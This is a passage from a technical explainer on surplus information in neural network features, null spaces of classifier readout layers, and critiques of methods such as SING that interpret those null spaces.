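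The networks were recurrent, which means that later layers send signals back to earlier ones, and each image went through the same layers four times. Each image contained one intact digit or item of clothing among scrambled fragments of others. The networks classified the intact object correctly 81.2 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent by chance. Linear probes for location, size and orientation had an average accuracy of 65.2 per cent on the first pass, then 73.0, 82.5 and 84.9 per cent on the next three. Chance was 50 per cent because each property took two values.

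To test whether the networks used the information, Thorat and colleagues ran them on a second version of an image, with the object moved, for example, and inserted the feedback signals from that run into the run on the original image. As a control, they inserted a disturbance of the same size in a random direction. On the third and fourth passes, when most of the clutter was disappearing from the networks' internal copy of the image, false location feedback to the input layer harmed classification more than the control did. Location helps the network ignore everything other than the object, even though it does not predict what the object is.

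The last layer's connection to itself gave the opposite result. Its signals also carried decodable information about these properties, but false signals there had no measurable effect, and removing the connection did not lower accuracy. A network can thus use information about a property in one part and leave it unused in another. This kind of information is not limited to recurrent networks. Thorat and colleagues point out that earlier work had found it in the primate visual cortex and in a purely feedforward network trained only to categorise objects.

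### Charging for surplus information

A network is more likely to drop surplus information if its training objective charges for it. The best-known objective of this kind is the information bottleneck. As Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) state it in *Drop-Bottleneck*, training should minimise

−*I(Z;Y)* + *β I(Z;X)*

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second charges an amount *β* for every bit of information about the input. Since *I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y)*, one can also write the objective as

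−(1 − *β*) *I(Z;Y)* + *β I(Z;X|Y)*

When *β* is between 0 and 1, the objective therefore rewards label information and penalises only the surplus. In the earlier example of eight shapes and four colours, features that record only the shape have a score of −3 + 3*β*. Recording the colour as well adds 2*β*, which makes the score worse. If *β* is greater than 1, the penalty for recording information exceeds the reward, and the best features record nothing.

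Mutual information is hard to compute for large networks, so practical methods use a substitute. The method of Kim and colleagues randomly sets features to zero, with a probability learned for each feature. Its penalty is the sum, over all features, of the feature's entropy multiplied by its probability of being kept. If two features carry the same information, this sum counts it twice, whereas mutual information would count it once. The method therefore discourages redundant features as well as irrelevant ones.

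Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared networks with and without an explicit penalty on extra information in their features. A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of human-chosen concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, from designated features on the way to its final answer. Its designers hoped that each feature would stand for one concept, but the usual training objective doesn't stop a feature from carrying other information too.

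The researchers chose a nuisance variable, one unrelated to the task, in each of two image collections. In MPI3D, which shows objects on a robot arm, they chose the vertical axis. In Shapes3D, which shows simple solids in a room, they chose the orientation. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about the nuisance variable the features removed, beyond what could already be inferred from the concepts.

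| Model | MPI3D, vertical axis | Shapes3D, orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 11.3% | 42.7% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Concept embedding model, a more flexible variant | 15.5% | 40.9% |
| Concept bottleneck model with an explicit charge | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the models in the first three rows solved the task almost perfectly. The ordinary networks kept substantial irrelevant information, and concept training did not reliably remove it. The estimates come from trained classifiers, so a zero means that these classifiers found no irrelevant information.

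With the weakest penalty that Almudévar and colleagues tried, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent on Shapes3D, so the task did not need the orientation. On MPI3D, accuracy fell to 92.7 per cent. With the strongest penalty, it fell to 24.9 per cent on Shapes3D and 30.1 per cent on MPI3D. Their method penalises everything outside the list of concepts, including properties that the task needs. These results come from small networks and simple images, and the percentages would not carry over to the large models of 2026.

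### Does ordinary training compress?

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that networks discard surplus information even without an explicit penalty for keeping it. According to their theory, which Kleinman and colleagues summarise, the network learns to fit the training data in the first phase of training, then compresses its features in the second by discarding details of the input that the task does not require. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby supported this with estimates of *I(Z;X)* at successive stages of training, made by sorting activations into bins.

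Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that the apparent compression depended on the estimation method and on the activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its total input. For example, suppose two images give a unit total inputs of 2 and 3. The tanh function, which flattens out near 1, turns these into about 0.96 and 0.995. With bins 0.1 wide, both values fall into the same bin, so the estimate treats the two images as indistinguishable. A ReLU unit would output 2 and 3, which fall into different bins. Both units still distinguish the images, and a probe with large enough weights could recover the difference from either one.

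In 2018, Saxe and colleagues and Goldfeld and colleagues both pointed to a deeper problem, which is that mutual information is degenerate in deterministic networks, as the first section described. If *I(Z;X)* stays the same throughout training, any change in the estimate must come from the binning. The dispute over whether *I(Z;X)* falls was therefore partly about the method used to estimate it.

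Usable information, the amount that a small trained decoder can extract, can fall during training even when mutual information cannot. It is also closer to what matters inside a network, because the next layers are themselves a limited decoder. However, a fall may only mean that the information has become too hard for the chosen decoder to extract.

Kleinman and colleagues first measured usable information in small networks trained on the checkerboard task, where the correct output is a direction and the board's dominant colour is needed only to work out that direction. After training, the last layer held one bit of usable information about the direction, the maximum, and approximately none about the colour. Versions with 10 and 20 colours gave similar results. But when they first trained the networks to report the colour for 20 epochs (passes through the data), some colour information remained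 in every case after they switched to the ordinary task.

For a more realistic test, they divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, into two arbitrary groups and trained a ResNet-18 to predict only the group. Usable information about the ten original classes rose early in training, although the network never received those labels. It fell around epoch 100, until the features held no more usable information about the class than the group itself provides. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's theory predicts this rise and fall.

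Whether information about the original classes fell depended on the batch size and the initial learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, computes each update from a small random batch of examples, so the updates are noisy. The information fell with batches of 64 or 128 images but not with 256 or more. It also fell with initial learning rates of 0.05 or higher, but at 0.01 it rose and stayed up. The network trained at 0.01 was still 95.8 per cent accurate, compared with about 96.5 for the others, so the surplus information did little harm.

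A different network ended up close to minimal. With CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 meaningful groups, the features ended up nearly minimal without a visible rise and fall. The evidence therefore supports the claim that noisy training often produces compression, but gives no reason to expect it in every network.

### When the features of a class merge

The strongest form of compression in ordinary classifiers is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. When a classifier fits its training images almost perfectly, images of the same class come to have nearly the same feature vector just before the readout, and the average vectors of the different classes spread out at equal angles.

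If the collapse were complete, the features would reveal the class of a training image and nothing else. In practice it is approximate, and the small variation left within a class can carry a lot of information. Suppose one feature is 1.001 for red squares and 0.999 for blue ones. The variance within the class is only one millionth, but a probe that subtracts 1 and multiplies by 1,000 recovers the colour perfectly. Noise or rounding much larger than 0.001 would prevent this.

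As a result, fine distinctions can survive training on coarse labels. Song and Shmatikov cite a 2016 finding by Huh and colleagues that networks trained to tell coarse classes apart can also distinguish the finer classes within them. The CIFAR-10 experiment shows that such distinctions can also disappear, at least for a small decoder, when training is noisy enough. So tight clustering of a classifier's features by class doesn't show whether a subclass can still be decoded.

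Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose a general reason why irrelevant activity should vanish. For each training example, let *h* be the features at some layer and *g* the direction in which a small change to the features would reduce the loss fastest, scaled by how fast. Averaging over all examples gives two matrices:

*H* = average of *hhᵀ*,  *G* = average of *ggᵀ*

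For a direction *n* of length one, *nᵀHn* is the average squared activity along *n*. Similarly, *nᵀGn* is the average squared sensitivity of the loss to changes along *n*. Their central hypothesis about representations is that training makes the two matrices proportional, *H = cG* for some positive number *c*. If so, irrelevant features disappear in three steps:

1. Suppose a small move along *n* doesn't change the loss on any training example, to first order. Then *g* has no component along *n* for any example, and *nᵀGn* = 0.
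2. Since *H = cG*, it follows that *nᵀHn* = 0.
3. An average of squares is zero only if every one of them is zero, so no training example produces any activity along *n*.

The converse also holds. A direction without activity is one to which the loss is insensitive.

In the last layer, the loss does not depend on the null component, so under exact proportionality that component would be zero for every training example. Of the three example networks in the previous section, which all output *a*, only the one that drops *b* would meet this condition. (This assumes some noise in the targets, because otherwise the loss is zero and so is every gradient.) But "irrelevant" here means that the loss does not depend on the information. If colour shifts the readout's score, as in the toy network of the first section, the theorem gives no reason to expect the colour to disappear.

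The argument for proportionality depends on a balance between two effects. Noise in the updates adds activity, mostly along directions with large gradients. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, reduces activity in all directions. Activity therefore persists only in directions where gradients keep adding to it.

Ziyin and colleagues prove this for fully connected layers trained with weight decay to a local minimum. The proof also requires that features have about the same length across all examples, that gradients do too, and that the averages of the features, the gradients and certain products of the weights have stopped changing. The researchers note that these conditions are hard to meet together because noisy updates normally keep the weights moving.

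In their experiments, the matrices agreed approximately. In the last layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the matrices' entries exceeded 0.7 early in training and continued to rise. Agreement was weaker in the convolutional layers of a network trained without labels. In fully connected networks, stronger weight decay always improved agreement.

The correlation between *H* and *G* can be high even when the features contain surplus information. In the example network that stores *a* and *b* in separate features and reads only *a*, the correlation is 0.87 if *b* has half the variance of *a*, yet a probe can recover *b* exactly. The theorem is best read as describing the direction in which noisy training with weight decay pushes the features, and its conclusion that the null component vanishes describes a limiting case.

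### Why irrelevant information survives

The gradient of the task's loss often provides no reason to remove it. In the example with two independent inputs, let *Aᵢ* be the weight with which feature *i* takes in the irrelevant number *b*, and let *Wᵢ* be the weight that the readout gives that feature. The output then contains *b* with a total weight of

*c = W₁A₁ + W₂A₂ + …*

With a squared-error loss, the gradient for *Aᵢ* is proportional to *Wᵢc*. Once the contributions of *b* to the output cancel, *c* is zero and so is the gradient, however much of *b* remains in the features. The gradient is also zero for any feature that the readout ignores.

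Weight decay shrinks such features, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, each step removes one part in 100,000 of a weight. After 100,000 steps, a weight that feeds an ignored feature still has 37 per cent of its original size. With a learning rate of 0.01, it still has 90 per cent. If there is no noise, a small copy of *b* is also just as easy to decode as a large one.

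Kleinman and colleagues attribute the disappearance of colour from the smallest checkerboard network to the noise of stochastic gradient descent. Weight decay cannot explain it, because they trained the network without any. Their explanation fits the result in the previous section that errors in the weights do more harm when the features carry irrelevant activity.

A network's starting point leaves a lasting trace, as expected if training removes only what interferes with the task. Networks that had first learned to identify the checkerboard's colour never fully lost that information. Hermann and Lampinen also compared networks by the pattern of similarities between their features for different images, and found that networks trained on one property resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on another property. Much of what a probe finds in a trained network may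 therefore be left over from its random initialization.

Another difficulty is that few parts of a natural image are entirely irrelevant to a task. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) split images into components, ordered either by how much they vary across a dataset or from coarse detail to fine. They then trained networks on one group of components at a time.

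On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a network reached 65 per cent accuracy from a band of fine detail in which people could no longer recognise the object. On CIFAR-10, the five strongest components account for 90 per cent of the variation and the other 3,067 for the rest, yet even the weakest group of components gave 20 per cent accuracy, twice the chance level. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that information about the label is spread redundantly over almost the whole image.

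The linear theory's clean division of input directions therefore fits real photographs poorly. Nearly every direction carries some information about the label, although most of that information is also available from other directions. A network could ignore many directions, but each one it keeps contains some label information mixed with details of lighting, texture and background. To suppress those details, the network must combine many inputs in the right way, which is harder than ignoring a few of them.

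### Noise and the cost of activity

*Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* (Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated and real brains to show how pressures to remove information compete with the tendency to keep it. The simulations were recurrent networks of 50 units, trained on a task that monkeys had also learned. Each trial shows one of two colours, then adds a square or a diamond with a thick or thin outline. Colour and shape together determine whether a reward follows, and neither predicts it alone. The width of the outline never matters, and the network could ignore the colour until the shape appears.

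During training, the researchers varied the amount of random noise in every unit and the size of a penalty on the units' squared activity, which represents the energy that real neurons consume. They then used linear probes to test for the colour just before the shape appeared and for the width while the shape was visible.

| Noise | Charge on activity | Early colour | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | easily decodable | easily decodable |
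| high | low | easily decodable | poorly decodable |
| low | high | easily decodable | poorly decodable |
| medium | medium | poorly decodable | poorly decodable |

All four kinds of network could solve the task, and performance suffered only when noise and charge were both high. At every setting, the width, which is never useful, was no easier to decode than the early colour, which the network needs later. Decoding of both stayed at least slightly above chance. Stroud and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks have difficulty fully blocking an input while it is still arriving.

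A simplified linear model explains the pattern. Accuracy is highest when responses to the relevant stimulus are strong, responses to the irrelevant one are weak, and the two overlap as little as possible. The penalty on activity favours weak responses to both. Responding to the irrelevant stimulus therefore has drawbacks and no benefit, but the drawbacks are too small to matter when there is little noise and the penalty is small.

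The initial weights also mattered here. When the connections from the stimuli started at zero, the width remained nearly undecodable throughout training. When they started with large random values, every property was easy to decode throughout training. Training put little pressure on these networks to change what they represented, because their costs were low enough or their initial weights were large enough.

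Recordings of 376 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys, starting with their first session on the task, most resembled the networks with medium noise and a medium penalty on firing. Between the first and second halves of the sessions, the combination of colour and shape that predicts the reward became easier to decode, while the early colour and the width became harder. The recordings fit the idea that brains also shed irrelevant information when keeping it takes a lot of energy, though according to *eLife*'s assessment, the evidence that the monkeys and the networks share the same mechanisms is incomplete.

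## Splitting a classifier's features with the null space of its last layer

Noise and weight decay reduce the component of a classifier's features that lies in the null space of its last layer, but they rarely eliminate it. The remaining component is easy to isolate because the last layer's weight matrix is known.

The split again uses the singular value decomposition, this time of the readout matrix, *W = USVᵀ*. The columns of *V* are perpendicular unit vectors in feature space. Each has a singular value, which is how much the logits change when the features move one unit along that vector. The matching column of *U* gives the pattern of that change across the classes. Moving the features along a direction with a singular value of zero doesn't change any logit.

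Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Keep Moving*, use the decomposition to split a network's activations as follows:

1. Take the readout matrix *W*, with one row for each of *C* classes and one column for each of *N* features. The bias adds the same constants whatever the features are, so it plays no part.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of *W*.
3. Choose the rank *r*, the number of singular values to treat as different from zero.
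4. Put the *r* columns of *V* with those singular values into a matrix *V₁*, and the other *N − r* columns into *V₀*. The projector onto the visible directions is *P₁ = V₁V₁ᵀ*, and the projector onto the null space is *P₀ = V₀V₀ᵀ*.
5. Split the features into a visible component *P₁z* and a null component *P₀z*, which add up to *z*.
6. Compute the logits from *P₁z* alone and check that they match the originals, apart from rounding error.

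A readout with three features, two classes and no bias is small enough to work by hand. Let the rows of *W* be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and let *z* = (3, 1, 2). The logits are 3 + 2 = 5 and 1 + 2 = 3. The decomposition gives three directions:

| Direction in feature space | Singular value | Effect on the two logits |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2)/√6 | √3 | raises both equally |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 1 | raises the first, lowers the second |
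| (1, 1, −1)/√3 | 0 | none |

The last direction, (1, 1, −1), spans the null space. Multiplying *z* by it entry by entry and adding the results gives 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. Dividing by its squared length, 3, gives 2/3, so the null component of *z* is (2/3, 2/3, −2/3). Subtracting this from *z* leaves (7/3, 1/3, 8/3). The logits are still 7/3 + 8/3 = 5 and 1/3 + 8/3 = 3.

The size of the null component depends on the scale of the features. Suppose we double the first feature and halve its weight, so that *z* = (6, 1, 2) and the first row of *W* is (1/2, 0, 1). Braun and colleagues rescaled neurons in the same way, and it doesn't change what the network computes. But the null component, converted back to the original units, is now 11/6 times (1, 1, −1) instead of 2/3 times. The null space is the same set of changes in both cases, but different vectors count as perpendicular to it. A difference in null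 component size between two networks may therefore partly reflect how each network scales its features.

### Changes that leave the probabilities alone

Most classifiers turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Adding a constant *c* to every logit multiplies both the results and their sum by *eᶜ*, which cancels, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

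A direction *v* therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged whenever *Wv* has the same value for every class, even if that value isn't zero. In the example, raising the third feature by one raises both logits by one. This direction and the null direction span a plane of changes that don't affect the probabilities, which contains all vectors whose first two entries are equal. Removing everything in that plane from (3, 1, 2) leaves (1, −1, 0), with logits of 1 and −1. The difference is still 2, and the probability of the first class is still 88 per cent. For any readout, subtracting the average row of *W* from every row and repeating the procedure gives this larger space, which has at most one more dimension than the null space.

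Training doesn't control this extra direction, because the gradients of the loss with respect to the logits sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average row of *W*, although weight decay shrinks it. The average logit is thus the product of the features and a remnant of the random initial weights, but it may still carry information about the image. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reconstructs images from logits after adding a constant to all of them. In one hockey scene, three players seemed to merge into one as the constant grew. Either the overall level of the logits carries some information about the content, or large shifts produce logits unlike those the reconstruction network was trained on.

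Even more changes leave the predicted class the same, because it depends only on which logit is largest. These changes don't form a subspace, because a small step may keep the class while a longer step in the same direction alters it. For reasons like these, Anthes and colleagues call the visible directions an "upper bound" on the space in which changes can affect the task. The visible component can also hold a lot of irrelevant information. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes given only the top logits of vision-language models could often predict the number or colour of background objects. The probes recovered little from two logits and more from a modest number.

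### Counting dimensions and choosing the rank

The rank of *W* can't exceed the number of classes, *C*, so a readout of *N* features has at least *N − C* null directions. Subtracting the average row from every row lowers the limit on the rank to *C* − 1, so at least *N − C* + 1 directions leave the probabilities unchanged. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The table lists the widths of ResNet-50 and of small and base vision transformers from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), and adds a transformer with 1,024 features.

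| Network | Features | Guaranteed null directions | Guaranteed directions that keep the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 1,048 | 1,049 |
| Vision transformer, 1,024 wide | 1,024 | 24 | 25 |
| Vision transformer, base | 768 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer, small | 384 | 0 | 0 |

These are minimums, since a readout with linearly dependent rows has more null directions. With fewer features than classes, there may be no null directions, in which case every change in the features changes at least one logit. Analysts then treat small singular values as zero and speak of an approximate null space.

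Computing even an exact null space requires a threshold, because rounding turns singular values that should be zero into very small numbers. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, by default ignores singular values below a threshold equal to the product of the largest singular value, the larger dimension of the matrix and the rounding error. For ResNet-50's readout in single precision, this threshold is about 0.02 per cent of the largest singular value.

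Choosing a higher threshold means deciding how much change in the logits to accept. If the features have a coordinate *c* along a direction with singular value *s*, deleting that direction changes the logits by a vector of length *s*|*c*|. Even with a singular value of 0.01, a coordinate of 300 gives a change of length 3, which is enough to overturn many predictions.

Small singular values can also matter most. Anthes and colleagues kept every nonzero singular value, but note that one could drop small ones when the readout directions for different classes are strongly correlated. For example, two similar breeds of dog might have the rows (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which give singular values of about 1.41 and 0.14. Features of (5, 10) then produce logits of 6 and 4, so the first breed gets a probability of 88 per cent. Dropping the smaller singular value makes both logits 5 and the probabilities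 equal, because the direction with the larger singular value changes both logits by the same amount, which doesn't affect the softmax probabilities. It is safer to subtract the average row from each row before applying a threshold, and then to measure how much the probabilities change on real inputs.

### Null, unoccupied and low-variance directions

The null space depends only on the readout's weights, so one can compute it without any data. It is easy to confuse with directions that the data never reach or along which they vary little. A readout that computes a single score from three unrelated features shows the difference.

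| Feature | Standard deviation in the data | Readout weight | Standard deviation of its contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| Third | 0 (the feature is always 0) | 5 | 0 |

The first feature lies in the null space, so no input can change the score through it. The third also contributes nothing on these data, but an unusual input that activated it would change the score. Braun and colleagues' linear networks had unoccupied directions of this kind.

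Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a dataset varies most. Here the largest component is the first feature, which has 99.99 per cent of the variance, but the readout gives it zero weight. Keeping only that component would discard everything that determines the score.

This also happens in trained networks. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to produce a signal that rotates in a plane, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a cue. The two largest principal components of the activity explained 99 per cent of the output's variance in a network with small output weights, but only 0.5 per cent in a network with large ones. In the network with large weights, activity along these two components rotated the same way under both cues, although the outputs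 rotated in opposite directions. Five components explained 90 per cent of the variance in that network's activity, but eight were needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance in its output.

The output may therefore depend on a component outside the largest few and not on the largest, so we need the weights to determine which components affect it.

### An idea from motor neuroscience

Neuroscientists used null spaces to explain how a brain can prepare a movement without making it. Motor cortex, which drives the muscles, becomes active well before an arm moves. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, treated muscle activity as a readout of many neurons and found that, while a monkey held still, the changes in its motor cortex cancelled out at the readout. For example, if a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons, its activity stays the same when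 one fires five more times a second and the other five fewer. Kaufman and colleagues call patterns that cancel out "output-null" and patterns that reach the muscles "output-potent", which correspond to the null and visible components.

They found evidence for the same arrangement between two brain areas. Dorsal premotor cortex sends signals to primary motor cortex, where preparatory activity is weaker, and output-null patterns accounted for most of this reduction. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* presents this as a possible explanation, an alternative to a gate made of inhibitory neurons.

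Researchers still dispute how general the null-space explanation is. Lebedev (2017), in *Commentary: Cortical activity in the null space*, argues that it appears to contradict some earlier results. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, recorded from a region that controls smooth eye movements. They found that preparatory changes in firing there predicted the movement, which is evidence that this activity is not confined to a null space. They suggest that the region's output sets how strongly vision drives the eyes, so the output can rise without moving the eyes.

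The analogy with classifiers is imperfect in two ways. Experimenters have to estimate the brain's readout from recordings, whereas a classifier's readout matrix is available to the last digit. And a brain keeps running. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), a review, describes output-null activity as essential to the overall computation even though it does not drive the muscles directly, because the network can turn it into output-potent activity later. In an ordinary classifier, nothing but the softmax follows the last layer, so the null component has no second chance to affect the answer. (Earlier layers lack this simple guarantee.)

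### Putting words to the null component

The projectors isolate the null component but don't show what it represents. In *Make it SING*, Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026) developed a method for describing it in ordinary language (Semantic Interpretation of the Null-space Geometry, or SING). SING relies on CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The angle between an image's vector and a phrase's vector therefore measures how well the phrase fits the image.

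For each classifier, SING needs a translator, a matrix *T* that turns the classifier's features into the CLIP vector of the same image. *Text2Concept* (2023) had already mapped the features of vision models to CLIP to compare them with text. Yadid and colleagues fit the translator by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They then remove the null component from an image's features *z* to get *z′ = z − P₀z*, and translate both vectors. The logits of *z* and *z′* are identical, so any difference between the translations comes from information that the readout does not use.

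Two scores, both in degrees, measure the difference:

- The Image Score (IS) is the angle between *Tz* and *Tz′*. It measures how far the description moves in any direction.
- The Attribute Score (AS) is the angle between *Tz* and a phrase, minus the angle between *Tz′* and the same phrase. It is positive if removing the null component brings the features closer to the phrase. For most tests, the phrase was "an image of a" followed by the correct class.

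Angles obey the triangle inequality, so the AS can never be larger in size than the IS. Yadid and colleagues consider a classifier good if it combines a high IS with a low AS. The null component of such a classifier would hold little about the class and more about features that should not affect the answer, such as background and pose. According to their supplement, differences below about 3 degrees in AS or 10 degrees in IS are barely perceptible. Their online demonstration, *SING* (2026), labels an IS above 12 degrees as substantial "semantic leakage", although the paper counts a high IS in a classifier's favour.

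They applied the method to five ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 feature vectors from each. DinoViT, a vision transformer, had the highest ratio of IS to AS, and ResNeXt-101 had the lowest. For most classes, removing DinoViT's null component changed the angle to the correct class by less than one degree. ResNet-50's scores were larger and varied more between classes, with porcupines and sports cars among the highest. There was no significant agreement between the two models' high-scoring classes, so the pattern comes from the models rather than the images.

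One can also add to the null component instead of removing it. Yadid and colleagues started from the features of sports cars and computed the direction that would bring the translation closest to "an image of a jellyfish". They projected that direction onto the null space and moved along it until the IS reached 40 degrees, which left the sports car logits unchanged. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the size of the AS towards the jellyfish, along with the number of null directions that each network's width guarantees.

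| Model | AS towards "jellyfish", degrees | Guaranteed null directions |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 12.38 ± 0.52 | 792 or 280 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.04 ± 0.25 | 1,048 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 11.15 ± 0.53 | 1,048 |
| BiT-ResNet | 9.19 ± 0.31 | 1,048 |
| DinoViT | 5.00 ± 0.59 | 24 |

EfficientNet has two numbers because the main text names version B4 and the supplement names the narrower B0. Yadid and colleagues conclude that DinoViT best resists this kind of manipulation, and they describe it as a security risk that an image's meaning can be changed without changing the decision. However, the experiment edits features directly. An attacker would need an actual image that produces the edited features, and such an image may not exist.

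### What the validation covers

The supplement compares null changes with random changes and with changes along directions that strongly affect the logits, all of the same length. Only the null changes left the logits almost unchanged. This confirms the linear algebra, but whether the translations mean what they appear to mean is a harder question.

On 2,000 images, the linear translator's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.895 with the true CLIP vector. That is an angle of about 27 degrees, much larger than most of the AS values. Some of this error cancels because the same translator produces both vectors in a comparison, but how much is unknown. More flexible translators were only slightly better, reaching at most 0.905. Replacing CLIP with EVA02, another vision-language model, did not change the order of the five classifiers.

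Yadid and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the visible components of the features, before and after translation. The accuracies before and after translation had a correlation of 0.97 across models, which is good evidence that translation preserves the relative quality of the visible components. This did not test the translation of the null component, the part that SING is meant to describe.

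The paper also shows images that a generator made from the translated vectors. They make the differences easy to see, but the generator adds details of its own, and the original classifier might not give both images in a pair the same logits. Yadid and colleagues base no measurements on these images.

### The DinoViT comparison

The supplementary code for *Make it SING* uses DinoViT's class token as the features. A vision transformer keeps this vector alongside its patch vectors to gather information from the whole image. The code takes the token after the final normalisation layer and passes it straight to the readout. The logits are therefore a linear function of the token, which makes it the right vector to split.

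The code sets DinoViT's width to 1,024 by default. If the model has that width, its null space may have as few as 24 dimensions. On average, a randomly chosen direction would have 2.3 per cent of its squared length in a null space of that size, compared with 51 per cent for the 1,048 dimensions guaranteed in ResNet-50. Removing the null component may therefore change DinoViT's features little because there is little to remove. A steering experiment confined to 24 dimensions also has few ways to move an image's features toward those of a jellyfish.

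The number of directions can't explain everything, because EfficientNet has fewer than ResNet-50 but a slightly higher steering score. The ratio of IS to AS is also less vulnerable to this objection, since a smaller null component lowers both scores. But the comparison is only weak evidence that DinoViT's training, rather than its width, keeps class information out of the null space.

It is also unclear which model DinoViT is. Yadid and colleagues cite Caron and colleagues' work on DINO, a method for training networks without labels, but the transformers there are 384 or 768 features wide, and a base transformer with 768 features might have had no exact null space to study. The best ImageNet accuracy Caron and colleagues reported with a linear readout was 80.1 per cent, whereas the supplement gives 84.0 for DinoViT. They also trained only on ImageNet, while *Make it SING* credits DinoViT's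 results to a large and diverse collection beyond ImageNet.

### Leaked or merely duplicated?

Yadid and colleagues say that class information has "leaked" into the null space when removing the null component changes how well the features match their class. They regard this as harmful and suggest moving the information back to where the readout can use it. But the null component may only hold a second copy of information already available to the readout, as with the shape in the earlier toy network.

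The AS doesn't distinguish between removing a redundant copy of information and losing that information. Suppose that the first two features both equal the shape, the third equals the colour, and the readout uses only the first and third. Ridge regression gives identical features equal weights, so the translator would estimate the shape as half the first feature plus half the second. If shape and colour both equal 1, the translation is (1, 1), at 45 degrees to the shape axis. Removing the second feature makes it (1/2, 1), at 63 degrees. The AS is −18 degrees, which is very large by SING's standards, although the readout still gets the exact shape from the first feature.

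For linear readouts, training itself favours the duplicate explanation. For each training example, let *e* be the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. If training with weight decay reaches a minimum, the gradient for the readout is zero:

average of *ezᵀ* + *λW* = 0

Here *λ* is the strength of the weight decay. Multiplying on the right by the null projector *P₀* removes the second term, because *WP₀* = 0, so the average product of the errors and the null component is zero. The cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the readout's weights, so any point where its gradient is zero is a minimum. Giving the null component some weight while keeping the existing weights therefore can't lower the loss on the training images, whatever linear information about the class that component contains.

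The argument doesn't rule out real losses. Training stops near a minimum, not exactly at one, and the null component might help a nonlinear decoder or help with images unlike those in the training set. A direct test would compare a decoder of the visible component with a decoder of the full features on new images, much as Ravulapalli and Chadha compared logits with features. Yadid and colleagues' scores are compatible with either result.

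### Features that no image produces

The translator learned from the features of real images, and removing the null component can produce vectors unlike any of them. ResNet-50's features are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. In the worked example, the features (3, 0, 2) have a null component of (1/3, 1/3, −1/3), and removing it makes the second feature −1/3. A linear translator still produces an output for such a vector, but its training data don't directly support that output.

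Part of the null component may also be the same for every image. If all images had a null component of (2/3, 2/3, −2/3), it would carry no information about any of them, but removing it would still shift every translation and produce nonzero scores. One remedy is to replace each null component with the average over many images, which removes only the differences between images. Another is to swap the null components of two images and check whether each description changes to match the image that supplied the null component.

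The classifiers that Yadid and colleagues trained on visible components partly address this worry, since the translations of those altered vectors remained useful for classification. But a newly trained classifier can adapt to a shift shared by all images, whereas the IS and AS count that shift as a change in meaning.

The steering results are the most open to doubt. A change of 40 degrees is larger than any example in the supplement's guide to interpreting the scores, where the largest is 36 degrees. The method also chooses the step by its effect on the translation, without requiring the result to resemble real features. If the features of real images hardly vary along some null direction, the translator has had little chance to learn how to translate changes in that direction, and reaching 40 degrees may take a very long step. The 12 degrees towards "jellyfish" would then reflect the translator's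 extrapolation as much as anything in the classifier.

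## Null spaces at earlier layers and in language models

Only the softmax follows a classifier's readout layer, so that layer's weights alone determine which feature changes leave the logits unchanged. Features at earlier layers pass through nonlinear functions such as ReLU, so a change that doesn't affect the output for one input may affect it for another.

### Directions that matter for some inputs

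Suppose a layer has two features, *z₁* and *z₂*, and the rest of the network computes

*y* = ReLU(*z₁*) + ReLU(*z₂*)

For an input with features (2, −1), the output is 2, and a small change in *z₂* doesn't affect it because ReLU turns every negative number into zero. For an input with features (2, 1), the output is 3, and raising *z₂* by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. The direction (0, 1) is therefore inert for the first input but not for the second. The direction (1, −1) is inert for the second input because the changes in the two features cancel, but moving the first input along it changes the output.

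The Jacobian *J* is the matrix of these sensitivities, with one row per output and one column per feature. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that feature. Here *J* is (1, 0) for the first input and (1, 1) for the second. The local null space at an input is the kernel of its Jacobian, meaning all directions *v* with *Jv* = 0. For features just before the readout, the Jacobian of the logits is *W* for every input, so the local null space is always the same.

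A local null space only describes small steps. Moving the first input by 3 along (0, 1) gives (2, 2) and doubles the output.

To rank directions by their effect across a dataset, one can average over its inputs:

*M* = average of *JᵀJ*
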